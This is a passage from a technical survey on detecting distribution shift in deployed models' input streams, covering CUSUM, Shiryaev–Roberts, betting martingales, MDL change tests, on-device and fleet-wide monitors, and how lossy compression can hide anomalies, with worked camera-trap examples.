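The table below shows how the same monitor responds to the three streams from the earlier examples. The last two columns show a second CUSUM, which uses the complexity-corrected score S, defined as the reference model's code length minus a generic compressor's. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the operator has tuned the second CUSUM to detect a rise in their mean from −0.5 to +0.2, so its increment is 7.78 (S + 0.15). Its threshold is also 9.21.

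| Stream | Mean code length | Pictures until an alarm | Mean corrected score | Pictures until an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures | 3.3 | about 64,000 | −0.5 | about 56,000 |
| Boats | 2.5 | practically never | +0.2 | about 4 |
| Deer behind leaves | 4.15 | about 6 | −0.45 | about 14,000 |

With plain code lengths, the monitor raises a complexity alarm after about six pictures of deer and never detects the boats. The guaranteed run length of 10,000 pictures doesn't prevent the complexity alarm, because it applies only to scores that follow f0, and the scores of busy pictures don't. Raising the threshold to guarantee a run length of a million pictures only delays the alarm to about nine pictures.

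With corrected scores, the monitor catches the boats in about four pictures, and the deer cause no more alarms than the guarantee allows. This depends on how evenly the compressor performs across different kinds of picture. If it encodes leaves so well that the deer score +0.05, as in the earlier variant of this example, the alarm again comes after six or seven pictures. If it uses so many extra bits on calm water that the boats score −0.8, the monitor never detects them.

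The operator could instead run two CUSUMs on the plain code length, one tuned to a rise and the other to a drop to 2.9. The boats would then trigger an alarm after about six pictures, but the pair's guaranteed run length would be only 5,000. Like the two-sided tests on batches, the pair would still raise complexity alarms.

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) proves that if the inputs are independent and a fixed score has the same distribution before and after a change, no sequential rule that uses only the scores can detect the change more often than it raises false alarms. The foreign pictures in the earlier example whose mean code length is exactly 3.3 would be such a case if the spread of their code lengths were also normal.

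### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

CUSUM keeps the evidence for the single most plausible change point. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, from the 1960s, adds up the evidence for all of them. Writing Λ_t for the ratio f1(x_t)/f0(x_t), the recursion is

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) · Λ_t, with R_0 = 0

After three inputs, R_3 = Λ1Λ2Λ3 + Λ2Λ3 + Λ3. The three terms measure the evidence that the change came at input one, two or three, respectively. CUSUM in effect tracks the largest term, so with an equivalent threshold Shiryaev–Roberts never raises an alarm later than CUSUM.

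The run-length guarantee holds because the average of f1/f0 over scores that follow f0 is exactly 1, so each normal input raises the expected value of R by 1. R therefore takes at least 10,000 normal inputs on average to reach a threshold of 10,000. CUSUM raises its alarm no earlier, so it has the same guarantee.

Kraevskiy and Prokhorov (2026), in *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE*, combine this statistic with a diffusion model. Their detector does not use code lengths. Like the Signal in the Noise detector, it checks whether normal inputs turn into Gaussian noise:

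1. A diffusion model, trained on normal data and given a summary of recent inputs, converts each new input into a list of values that should look like draws from a bell curve.
2. The program takes the lists from the latest 20 to 25 inputs and computes their maximum mean discrepancy from Gaussian noise. This is a distance between distributions that is zero only if the two are identical.
3. The distance updates the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Nobody knows the size of the coming shift, so f1 is an average over many possible sizes.
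4. Simulations of normal data set the threshold, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period should be at most 5%.

The experiment used 1,000 simulated streams for each of four changes. The last column gives the range for three simpler detectors, including a CUSUM on the distance between the window's mean and the normal mean.

| Change | False alarms | Missed changes | Mean delay in steps | False alarms of the simpler detectors |
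|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of points rotate by 90 degrees | 1.9% | 9.7% | 16.9 | 24.1% to 67.0% |
| Four clusters merge into one | 2.9% | 15.3% | 29.3 | 0% to 79.7% |
| One cluster turns into a ring | 1.8% | 9.2% | 15.3 | 23.2% to 57.0% |
| Handwritten zeros become ones | 18.7% | 4.2% | 6.7 | 18.5% to 98.7% |

The detector that scored 0% never raised an alarm. On the three artificial changes, which involve points in a plane, the diffusion method stayed within its 5% limit on false alarms. On images, its false-alarm rate was almost four times that limit, and running the diffusion path more carefully only reduced the rate to 16.5%.

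Kraevskiy and Prokhorov traced the excess to the reference model. For normal zeros, values that should have had a variance of 1 averaged a variance of 0.845, so normal images already differed from the noise used to set the threshold. The sequential part of the method was the same in all four tests, but its error rates held only when the model described normal data accurately. They did not hold on the study's only real images, which had 256 values each. An operator can avoid part of this problem by setting the threshold from held-out normal scores instead of a theoretical distribution.

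### Monitoring by betting

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts need the distribution f0. Betting methods require only a quantity whose average on normal inputs is known. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each new input. A function f gives the input a value, and the gambler's wealth changes according to how far that value is from its normal average:

E_t = E_{t−1} · (1 + λ r_t), where r_t = f(x_t) − (average of f on normal inputs)

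The constant λ sets the size of the bet and must be small enough that the wealth never falls below zero. On normal inputs the bets are fair, so the wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next bet equals its current value. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1%, no matter how long the betting continues.

This guarantee is stronger than a bound on the average run length, which allows false alarms as long as they are rare. But a bettor who has been losing money for months before the change has little left to bet when it comes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a remedy from earlier work and stakes a fresh unit at every input. The total wealth then follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with 1 + λr_t in place of Λ_t, and the guarantee becomes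 an average run length of at least the threshold.

In the camera example, f could be the share of held-out normal pictures with a shorter code length than the new one. This share averages 0.5 on normal pictures and 0.76 after the rise to 3.7. With λ = 1, the wealth then grows by a factor of about 1.23 per picture and reaches 10,000 after a little over 40 pictures. CUSUM takes only 18, but it requires specifying the two bell curves.

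The gambler may also change f at any time, as long as the choice uses only past inputs. Changing f helps because a fixed f, such as a code length, responds only to changes in one direction. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the program repeatedly estimates when a change might have happened, trains a small classifier to tell the inputs before that moment from those after it, and uses the classifier as f for the next bet.

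The normal average of f is never known exactly, so the program estimates it from a calibration set of normal inputs. Zhou and colleagues prove that the run-length guarantee holds in the limit of a large calibration set, provided that the choice of f does not depend on that set and the classifiers are not too flexible. In simulations, 30 calibration inputs were enough for target run lengths up to 10,000, but 10 were too few for the longest target.

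They tested the method on three kinds of stream, with 30 calibration inputs each:

- In restaurant reviews, the share that mention the restaurant's ambience rose from 52% to 88%.
- In photographs of seabirds, the share with a yellow bill rose from 17% to 64%. In another version, the share with a white crown rose from 30% to 95%.
- In clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, the supplier updated the model.

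The adaptive monitors detected the change in the notes faster than monitors with a fixed score, and the best adaptive monitors also beat the fixed ones on reviews and birds. One fixed monitor measured how far each review had moved towards a written description of the true change, but was still slow. Even a score designed for the right shift can therefore respond to it weakly, which is a concern for code-length monitors.

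In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bird has a yellow beak, and the program bets on how often the answer is yes. An operator can tell the language model which kinds of change matter. In principle, this avoids alarms caused only by changes in complexity, because a question about species has the same answer whether the leaves behind the animal are wet or dry. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that a proposed question may only be correlated with the real cause. For example, some questions on the white-crown streams were about dark heads.

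### Predicting which input is more recent

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, base their test on a simpler question. Their program pairs each new input with a random stored one, shuffles the pair, and has a small neural network predict which is more recent. If the input distribution hasn't changed, the network is right half the time, however well its developers trained it. After each prediction, the program adds the new input to the training data and updates the network.

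A correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The program raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, so the earliest possible alarm comes after 13 correct answers in a row. The wealth tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. At 80% accuracy, an alarm takes about 26 inputs.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 images, which they switched abruptly from clean to corrupted. They compared it with two martingales that use the distance from a new input to its nearest stored neighbour, measured either in pixels or in the features of a pretrained network. The table gives the mean number of images until an alarm for some of the 15 corruptions, with the share of missed changes in brackets where it was above zero:

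| Corruption | Recency prediction | Pixel distance | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 21.0 | 272.8 (81%) | 391.6 (93%) |
| Snow | 24.2 | 269.6 (48%) | 181.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.5 | 86.2 | 107.1 |
| Defocus blur | 52.4 | 126.7 | 255.5 (38%) |
| JPEG compression | 312.6 | none (99%) | 117.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 68.8 | 125.1 (32%) | 195.7 (15%) |

The averages leave out missed changes, which makes the two distance methods look better than they are. Recency prediction missed no changes in 100 trials per corruption and was fastest on 13 of the 15 corruptions. It was slow on JPEG compression, which is hard to see in such small images.

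The method raised two false alarms in 300 runs on simulated runway images without any shift. This rate of 0.67% is within its 1% guarantee, although two false alarms are too few to confirm the rate precisely.

Recency prediction needs no estimate of complexity and detects both noise, which makes images busier, and blur, which makes them simpler. But it will raise an alarm for any visible difference, and the network learns to detect artificial snow after about 24 images. It therefore does not miss foreign inputs because they are simple, but it does not reduce the number of alarms caused by changes in complexity and may well increase it.

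### Testing one window at a time

A window test collects N inputs and compares them with a reference sample. In the camera example, the operator could average the code lengths in separate windows and choose the threshold that gives an average run length of 10,000 pictures. Suppose that the change comes at the start of a window:

| New mean code length | Delay with windows of 16 | Delay with windows of 64 |
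|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | about 19 pictures | 64 pictures |
| 3.4 | about 620 pictures | about 205 pictures |

The best window is smaller when the change is larger. CUSUM has no window length to set, but its operator must similarly choose which change to tune it to.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on the RESISC45 collection, then tested them on pictures of the same kinds of scene from another collection, UCMerced. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for a small network, ResNet-18, and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a larger one, ViT-B/16. The monitors tested the features the classifiers computed, not code lengths.

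The shift was hard to detect from single images. Six detectors that used ResNet-18 had AUROCs between 0.713 and 0.773. Tests on windows of images detected the shift more reliably, and most improved as the windows grew. The Cramér–von Mises test, which compares two distributions over their whole range, had a high detection rate with only 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance needed larger windows to work well.

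Combining evidence from several scores could explain this difference. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.773 means that their means are about one standard deviation apart. Averaging 16 independent scores at a time cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, so the means would be more than four standard deviations apart and the AUROC would be above 0.99.

The comparison measured only how often each test flagged shifted windows, so it can't be used to compare false alarm rates, and a test that flagged every window would get a perfect score. The best test varied between classifiers and target collections. A larger window also delays the alarm on a drone, which may have flown a long way by the time it has taken 64 pictures.

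### Bits saved by splitting a window

Compression also provides a change-point test of its own, which doesn't need a reference model fitted in advance. The minimum description length (MDL) change statistic takes the latest 2h inputs and asks whether coding the two halves separately saves bits:

Φ = (1/2h) · [length of the whole window under one code − total length of the halves under two codes]

As in the atypicality test, each length includes the bits needed to describe the code itself. *Detecting Hierarchical Changes in Latent Variable Models* (Fukushima and Yamanishi, 2020) develops a version of this test and proves a bound on its false alarms.

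Suppose the camera's log records whether each picture shows an animal. Animals appear in 10 of the first 100 pictures and 40 of the next 100. One code for all 200 pictures needs 162.3 bits for the data and 4.2 bits for the unknown share of pictures with animals. Separate codes for the first and second 100 pictures need 46.9 and 97.1 bits for the data, plus 3.7 bits each for the shares. Splitting therefore saves about 15 bits, or 0.075 bits per picture.

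Kraft's inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm, as it did for the corrected score. If nothing has changed, the probability of saving s bits or more is at most 2^−(s − c), where c is the number of bits needed to describe the single code, here 4.2. For a saving of 15 bits, the bound is about 1 in 1,800. If the number of animals had risen only from 10 to 30, the saving would be about 6 bits and the bound about 1 in 4, which is too weak to justify an alarm.

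According to *Descriptive Dimensionality and Its Characterization of MDL-based Learning and Change Detection* (Yamanishi, 2019), the probabilities of both false alarms and misses fall exponentially as the amount of data grows. But this bound applies to one window at a time. A monitor that tests a sliding window after every picture makes thousands of tests, so it needs a higher threshold to limit false alarms. It also has to wait h pictures after a change for the change to reach the middle of the window.

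Unlike a one-sided CUSUM, this test detects shorter codes as easily as longer ones. It still responds to complexity, because the best code for busy pictures differs from the best code for plain ones. Fukushima and Yamanishi offer a partial remedy for data that fall into hidden groups. They split the code length into one part for the groups and another for the data within each group, and test separately for a change in the number of groups. On a camera stream, this might distinguish a change in how deer look from a change in how common they are or the arrival of a new species. Their experiments used networks of connected nodes, so this use is untested.

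### Correlated inputs

Camera traps often take several pictures of the same animal within seconds. Suppose the forest camera takes three nearly identical pictures each time. CUSUM then adds the same increment three times, which has the same effect as dividing the threshold by three. The average run length falls from about 64,000 pictures to about 380, so chance alarms occur every four days instead of every 21 months, even though none of the pictures is foreign or unusually complex.

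Betting methods have the same weakness. Luo and colleagues assume that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Neighbouring video frames are not exchangeable, so Luo and colleagues took one random image from each simulated taxi run of about 30 images. A camera operator could likewise keep one picture per visit. This restores most of the independence, but it leaves the monitor with fewer inputs, so detection takes more days.

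Sliding windows create correlation even when the inputs are independent, because consecutive windows share most of their contents. In their experiments, Kraevskiy and Prokhorov used sliding windows and set the threshold on windows that slid the same way. This keeps the false-alarm rate consistent, but the proof that the detection delay is nearly the shortest possible covers only windows that don't overlap. Setting the threshold on whole stretches of normal recording, kept in their original order, would similarly help when pictures arrive in bursts.

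### Slow drift and a moving baseline

A fixed baseline becomes wrong as the seasons change. The table shows how the CUSUM monitor from the first example responds if the mean code length of familiar pictures moves away from 3.3 and stays at the new level:

| Actual mean code length | Average pictures until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 3.30 | about 64,000 |
| 3.35 | about 8,500 |
| 3.40 | about 1,400 |
| 3.50 | about 110 |
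| 3.70 | about 19 |

A rise of 0.1 bits per dimension, a quarter of the standard deviation, makes alarms about 45 times as frequent. A baseline that was too low from the start also makes them more frequent. An average over 30 normal pictures typically differs from the true mean by about 0.07, and if it is too low by that much, the average run length drops to about 3,600. A calibration set of 30 can therefore be much too small for CUSUM, even though it gave acceptable averages in Zhou and colleagues' simulations of betting.

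The operator could use a moving baseline, such as the average code length of the last 1,000 pictures. But like the adaptive Huffman tree for audio, this baseline absorbs slow shifts as well as seasonal ones. If the mean code length rises by 0.5 bits per dimension over 100 days, a monitor with a fixed baseline usually raises an alarm within about a month. The moving baseline lags by only 0.025 bits, so the average wait for an alarm is about 23,000 pictures, or 230 days. The MDL test has the same weakness, since two neighbouring halves of a window look alike when the change is slow.

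Recency prediction keeps comparing new inputs with stored old ones, so slow changes can add up. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues had a small robot dock repeatedly at a target, covering slightly more of the target with white strips after each attempt. Their monitor raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Neither distance method raised an alarm before the failure. But with a fixed reference, every change of season counts as a shift, so the operator of a forest camera would need stored pictures from the same time of year.

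The scoring program can also change. Zhou and colleagues point out that their guarantee fails if the language model that answers the yes-or-no questions drifts, as it might if its supplier replaces it without notice. A compression monitor has the same problem. If a software update makes the generic compressor 2% more efficient on the forest pictures, their mean corrected score rises from −0.5 to −0.42. The average run length then falls from about 56,000 to about 7,000, below the guaranteed 10,000, even though the pictures haven't changed. An operator can catch this by keeping a fixed set of normal pictures and rescoring it after each update.

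## Running the monitor on a local device

Many deployed models run on phones, cameras and sensors. Their operators could send every input to a server and monitor the stream there, but this takes bandwidth, delays the alarm and moves private data off the device. Keriven, Garreau and Poli (2018), in *NEWMA*, point out that phones and body-worn cameras can record sensitive data, so a monitor should ideally store no raw data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Responsive DNN Adaptation for Video Analytics against Environment Shift*, report that for cameras in vehicles, communication could take up more than 60% of the response time when a server had to pick a better model for a new scene and send it over a link of 10 megabits per second.

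Small models on devices also need monitoring more than large models do. Zhao and colleagues compared a small object detector, built for mobile hardware, with the large model that supplied its training labels. In unfamiliar scenes, the small model lost up to 52% of its accuracy, while the large one lost less than 15%.

A device usually has no room to store raw inputs or a large second network, and nobody labels its data. These limits rule out several methods described in earlier sections. Recency prediction stores old inputs and keeps training a network, and one diffusion-based score takes up to 1,100 network evaluations per image. CUSUM stores only a running total and a few constants, but computing a good score for it is difficult.

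### Two averages instead of a stored window

NEWMA needs neither stored inputs nor a known normal average. A function Ψ turns each input into one or more numbers, and the program keeps two running averages of them:

fast average: z_t = (1 − Λ) z_{t−1} + Λ Ψ(x_t)

slow average: z′_t = (1 − λ) z′_{t−1} + λ Ψ(x_t)

Because Λ is larger than λ, the fast average follows recent inputs more closely. The program raises an alarm when the distance between the two averages reaches a threshold. Keriven and colleagues prove that this distance is proportional to the difference between a weighted average of the latest B inputs and a weighted average of everything before them, where B is

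log(Λ/λ) / log[(1 − λ)/(1 − Λ)], rounded up

With Λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, B is 40. A sliding-window test that compares the latest 40 inputs with the 40 before them must store 80 inputs, or about 246 kilobytes for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. NEWMA stores only the two averages. If Ψ consists of many suitable random functions, the distance between these averages approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, which the diffusion-based change detector also used.

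For a code-length monitor, Ψ(x) can simply be the code length. The memory saving then matters much less, since a sliding window would hold 80 numbers instead of 80 images. The remaining advantage is not having to know the normal mean, but the drawback is that the slow average is a moving baseline.

At the forest camera, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.047 in normal operation. If the mean code length suddenly rises from 3.3 to 3.7 bits per dimension, as in the first CUSUM example, the expected difference grows to 0.22 within about 40 pictures and then shrinks as the slow average catches up. After 300 pictures it is 0.02, so a monitor that hasn't raised an alarm by then probably won't detect the change. With the earlier slow drift of 0.5 bits over 100 days, the expected difference never exceeds 0.004.

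### Eight detectors for a phone

Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023), in *Nazar*, designed a system that monitors image models on phones and adapts them when their inputs change. They considered eight detectors and checked each for four obstacles to running it on a phone:

| Detector | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Threshold on the classifier's highest probability | None |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on these probabilities | Needs a batch of inputs |
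| Outlier Exposure | Needs examples of drifted data |
| Mahalanobis distance | Needs examples of drifted data |
| ODIN | Needs examples of drifted data, and backpropagation |
| Generalized ODIN | Needs backpropagation |
| SSL | Needs a second model |
| CSI | Needs a second model |

Some compressed models don't support backpropagation, which runs through the network in reverse. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of normal data. The objection to it does not apply to every version, since Zhao and colleagues fit theirs to training data alone and use it on mobile devices.

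The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did slightly better than the simple threshold on batches of more than four images, and worse on smaller ones. Hao and colleagues still chose the threshold because the gain in accuracy was small and a batched test requires deciding how long a phone should collect inputs and what it should do when it has too few. Like the threshold, CUSUM would avoid these decisions, because it updates after every input.

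The phone flags an image when the classifier's highest probability is below 0.9. Single flags are noisy, so the phone sends each result to a server along with its location, the time and the model version. The server searches for circumstances shared by many flags, such as a place or a type of weather, and adapts the model to each cause separately. On photographs taken from cars, this raised accuracy by 15% on average over existing approaches. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how good the detector is. By default, each phone also uploads 1% of its inputs for retraining, which gives up some of the privacy that local monitoring is meant to protect.

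PNG size would meet all four of Nazar's requirements, but on its own it misses simple foreign inputs. The complexity-corrected score needs a generative model fitted to normal inputs, which violates the requirement for no second model unless the device already runs such a model for another purpose.

### Sharing the work with a server

A device can also leave the statistical test to a server. OCLADS, a system presented in *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* (Marinova, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), does this for devices with too little memory to detect a shift themselves. A small model on the device gives every image an anomaly score. From each batch of 64 images, the device sends the server those that score at least 0.25, and always at least 15 images.

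The server then decides whether the distribution has changed since the previous batch:

1. It fits a one-class classifier to older images and uses it to score the two latest batches.
2. It measures the difference between the two distributions of scores.
3. It shuffles the images between the two batches many times and checks how often chance alone gives a difference as large.
4. If this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, it reports a shift and sends the device an updated model.

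A 5% error rate per test means roughly one false detection every 20 rounds, or 1,280 images. This is tolerable because a false detection only triggers an unnecessary model download, but the rate would be far too high if a person had to investigate each detection.

Marinova and colleagues concentrate on abrupt shifts, and comparing neighbouring batches would miss slow ones. The server also tests a selection of the images instead of the whole stream. A new model on the device may select different images, so an update could look like a shift even if the inputs haven't changed. If the server misses a real shift, the outdated model stays on the device and keeps choosing worse images for training. The system also needs correct labels to reach the server in time for each training round, which many operators can't arrange.

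MOCHA, a system by Zhao and colleagues, runs a shift detector on the device. The detector measures how far each video frame's features are from those of the training data and averages this distance over a window of frames. The device uploads nothing for shift detection until the average crosses a threshold, which raises an alarm. It then starts uploading a sample of frames to the cloud, where a large vision-language model identifies their location, weather and time of day. If the cloud model finds no change, it cancels the alarm. Otherwise the device switches to a stored model for a similar scene and trains it further if necessary.

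Zhao and colleagues set the device's threshold low enough to catch most real changes, because the cloud can cancel false alarms. A false alarm then uses some bandwidth and computation instead of a person's time. But a shift that the device misses never reaches the cloud. If the device's score were a one-sided code length, the device would never send the boat pictures from the earlier examples.

Cloud confirmation could also filter out alarms caused by input complexity, provided the operator asks the cloud model about the changes that matter for the application. MOCHA would confirm an alarm triggered by rain, since weather is one of the three attributes it checks and its operators want a different model for rainy scenes. The operator of a camera trap could instead ask about unfamiliar animals, and the cloud model could then cancel an alarm triggered by wet leaves.

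### Weak evidence from each input

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor small enough to run as a hardware circuit beside the model. It checks eight numbers for every input: the mean and standard deviation of the input, three summaries of activity inside the network and three measures of the classifier's confidence. The monitor stores the normal range of each number for each class the classifier can predict, and flags an input if any of the eight falls outside its range. The ranges and matching patterns take 5,760 bits of storage, and the circuit reaches a decision in two clock cycles once it has the eight numbers.

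With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the monitor flagged 1.03% of normal test images and 13.6% of house numbers. It therefore misses about 86 of every 100 foreign images, and Sateesan and Dushku don't claim that it can judge single inputs. But a lasting shift raises the flag rate to 13 times its normal level, which becomes obvious after a while. The table shows what several alarm rules would do with these two rates if flags were independent:

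| Alarm rule | Inputs until a false alarm | House numbers until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 97 | 7 |
| Two flags among three inputs | about 4,800 | about 36 |
| Four flags among six inputs | about 9.2 million | more than 450 |
| CUSUM on the flags | at least 9.2 million | about 70 |

Sateesan and Dushku use the second rule in their prototype and suggest the third as a more cautious alternative. CUSUM allows no more false alarms than the third rule and detects the house numbers several times faster, because it also uses flags that are further apart. It needs to store only one number. These calculations would be too optimistic for a camera that takes several pictures of the same animal. Sateesan and Dushku recommend testing any such rule on normal recordings in their original order.

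Combining many inputs cannot make up for a score that barely responds to the shift. At the highest severity, the monitor flagged 76.2% of images with altered contrast and 15.3% of foggy ones, but less than 2.3% of images with blur and several other corruptions. If a corruption raises the flag rate from 1.03% to 2.3%, a CUSUM with the same run length needs about 2,700 inputs to detect it. Compressed size responds to blur much more directly and could be added to this design as a ninth number. The monitor checks both ends of each range, so it could flag files that are too small or too large.

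The same monitor also detects faults in the memory that holds the classifier's weights, so a flag doesn't always mean that the inputs have changed. In a test with random changes to these weights, it flagged at least 66.5% of inputs when the damage reduced accuracy substantially, and about 1% when the damage was harmless. After an alarm, an operator therefore has to check the device as well as the scene. A monitor that measures only the inputs avoids this ambiguity but cannot detect a damaged model.

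### File size as a free score

Many devices already compress their data before storing or sending it. *Anomaly Detection based on Compressed Data* (Marchioni, Enttsel and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement in sensor networks, where a simple encoder runs on the device and a decoder that may need much more computation runs in the cloud. Obtaining the size of each compressed input then takes almost no extra computation, and a CUSUM on that size adds a few arithmetic operations per input.

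If the device already compresses its inputs with a learned codec fitted to normal data, the compressed size is a code length under a reference model and can reveal unfamiliar inputs, although some will increase the distortion instead of the size. Most cameras use a standard format such as JPEG, which isn't fitted to images from the site, so the file size mostly measures complexity. The corrected score subtracts this complexity, so the device already has the correction but still has to compute the code length under a reference model.

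An operator could save energy by running the reference model on only a sample of inputs, since a lasting shift also shows up in a sample. In the forest-camera example, CUSUM on the corrected score detected the boats after about four pictures. If the device scored one picture in ten, scoring would use a tenth of the energy, and detection would take about 40 pictures, or less than half a day at 100 pictures a day. None of the systems described in this section combines a compression rate with a change-point rule and a complexity correction, so they provide no error rates or measurements of resource use for such a design.

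### What lossy encoding hides

Lossy codecs save space by discarding details that matter little for reconstructing normal data, but an anomaly may show up in those details. Marchioni and colleagues analyse this for signals whose components follow bell curves. Their compressor is tuned to normal signals and achieves the best possible trade-off between rate and distortion. It drops any component whose variance is below a threshold θ and encodes the rest with an average squared error of θ.

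Suppose that a vibration sensor on a machine records a strong slow component with variance 1.8 and a weak fast one with variance 0.2. A fault leaves the total energy unchanged but splits it equally, so both variances become 1. The score is the ideal code length of the compressed signal under a code for normal signals, not the size of an actual file. The mean score of faulty signals minus that of normal ones is

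ζ = 1/(2 ln 2) · Σ (1/λ_j − 1)(1 − θ/λ_j)

where λ_j is the normal variance of component j and the sum covers the components that survive compression. In this example it gives:

| θ | Energy lost from normal signals | Extra bits for a faulty signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +2.56 |
| 0.1 | 10% | +1.14 |
| 0.18 | 18% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 35% | −0.23 |

Without compression, a faulty signal takes more bits to encode than a normal one because its fast component has five times the normal energy. Stronger compression removes more of the fast component and leaves the slow component, which has less energy than normal in a faulty signal and so takes fewer bits. At a loss of 18%, the two effects cancel exactly, and even a two-sided test on the mean code length would not detect the fault.

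Marchioni and colleagues prove that at least one such critical level exists whenever the anomaly has the same total energy as the normal signal but spreads it evenly over all components, while the normal signal does not. They also prove that randomly chosen anomalies increasingly resemble this case as the number of components grows. In simulations with 32 components, a likelihood detector and a one-class classifier both failed at around the predicted level of distortion. Detectors given the anomaly's distribution failed completely only at the highest distortion.

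The practical results look slightly better than an operator could expect because Marchioni and colleagues reversed any AUROC below 0.5, so 0.2 counted as 0.8. This assumes that the operator knows which side of the critical level the codec is on, and therefore whether anomalies take more or fewer bits. The assumption of equal energy also matters, since a fault that makes the whole machine vibrate more can remain detectable under stronger compression.

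A follow-up, *RDD* (Enttsel, Marchioni and colleagues, 2025), keeps anomalies detectable by adding a minimum difference in code length as a third requirement, besides rate and distortion. The optimal compressor then moves some bits from the strongest components to the weakest, which matter little for reconstruction but a lot for detection. It therefore needs more bits to reach the same distortion, or causes more distortion with the same number of bits.

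Enttsel and colleagues found the same trade-off with real images. They adapted JPEG to handwritten digits and used added noise as the anomaly. The ordinary approach preserves coarse structure and discards the finest detail first, but their version kept the finest detail more accurately than medium-sized detail. They also trained a neural codec on CIFAR-10, with blurred images as anomalies. In both experiments, the detector used Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual the compressed values were. The results therefore support keeping more detail in the file, but they don't show that file size reveals the anomaly.

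A monitor on the device can score the original input before the lossy encoder discards anything, whereas a monitor in the cloud receives only what the encoder has kept. If an operator uses a lossy codec's own rate as the score, the score also depends on the codec's quality setting, and changing that setting to save bandwidth can hide a fault or reverse its effect on the rate.

### False alarms across a fleet

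A false alarm rate that is acceptable on one device can produce too many alarms across thousands. Suppose a company has 10,000 devices that each process 1,000 inputs a day, and every monitor has an average run length of one million inputs. Each device raises a false alarm about once every 1,000 days, but the fleet raises about 10 a day, even if no device's inputs have shifted.

Raising the threshold effectively reduces chance alarms. To reduce them to one a month across the fleet, each monitor needs an average run length of 300 million inputs. With the CUSUM on code lengths from the forest camera, this raises the detection delay only from about 28 inputs to about 39. But the calculation assumes that every device has an accurate baseline. In the earlier drift example, a baseline that was wrong by 0.1 bits per dimension made alarms about 45 times as frequent. If 100 devices, 1% of the fleet,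 had alarms 45 times as often as the rest, they would produce 4.5 false alarms a day at the original threshold.

Chance alarms are scattered, while a change in the weather affects many devices at once. On the morning of the first snow, thousands of cameras may raise a complexity alarm, and a reasonable increase in the threshold won't prevent this. The operator can, however, use clustering to filter out chance alarms. Suppose the 10,000 devices are spread evenly over 100 regions, and the operator investigates only when at least three devices in one region raise an alarm on the same day. At the original threshold, chance alarms would then prompt an investigation about once every two months instead of ten times a day. Snow would still prompt one, but the operator would see a single regional event with an obvious explanation. Nazar's search for common circumstances works on the same principle.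 The rule would miss a fault that affects only one camera.

The company can also combine the scores themselves. *Distributed Monitoring for Data Distribution Shifts in Edge-ML Fraud Detection* (Karayanni, Shahla and Hsiao, 2024) does this for payment data on phones. Each phone maintains a t-digest, which summarizes a distribution as a limited number of cluster averages and their weights. After a set number of transactions, the phone sends its summary to a server, which merges the summaries and calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the new and original data.

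Karayanni and colleagues compared this estimate with the exact statistic, using 100,000 real card transactions as original data and another 100,000 as new data. The median error was below 0.004, and below 0.002 when they simulated a shift by increasing the amounts spent. They cite gaps of 0.03 to 0.05 as the usual sign of a significant change. The method suits code lengths well because each input's code length is a single number.

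Pooling data across the fleet makes very small shifts detectable. Suppose the mean code length on every device rises by 0.02 bits per dimension, a twentieth of its standard deviation. The gap between the cumulative distributions is then about 0.02. With one day's data from one device, random variation alone produces a gap above 0.043 in 5% of tests, so the shift is undetectable. With one day's data from the whole fleet, that figure falls to 0.0004. The t-digest's error is then larger than the random variation, but still only about a fifth of the gap. To detect this shift, the operator would have to set the alarm threshold below the usual 0.03.

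A pooled test also replaces 10,000 monitors with one. If the server tests once a day with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000, the whole fleet has, on average, one false alarm in nearly three years.

Pooling can hide a shift that affects only a few devices. If 100 of the 10,000 cameras start sending completely unfamiliar pictures, the gap in the pooled distribution is at most 0.01, however extreme their code lengths are. Karayanni and colleagues let the server keep separate merged summaries for different groups, such as users in one city or age range. Camera operators could group devices by region or camera model, but a single broken camera would still need its own monitor. Grouping also requires each device to report details about itself or its user, and narrower groups reveal more about individual people.

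## Monitoring text inputs by perplexity

Operators of language models can score incoming prompts in much the same way as images. A language model predicts each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) from the tokens before it, so it is an autoregressive model and gives every text a code length. Researchers usually report that code length as perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = 2^(code length in bits / n)

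A perplexity of 16 means an average of 4 bits per token. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between 16 equally probable tokens. Here is a short sentence with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| deer | 1/512 | 9 |
| crossed | 1/64 | 6 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
| road | 1/4 | 2 |
| . | 1/4 | 2 |

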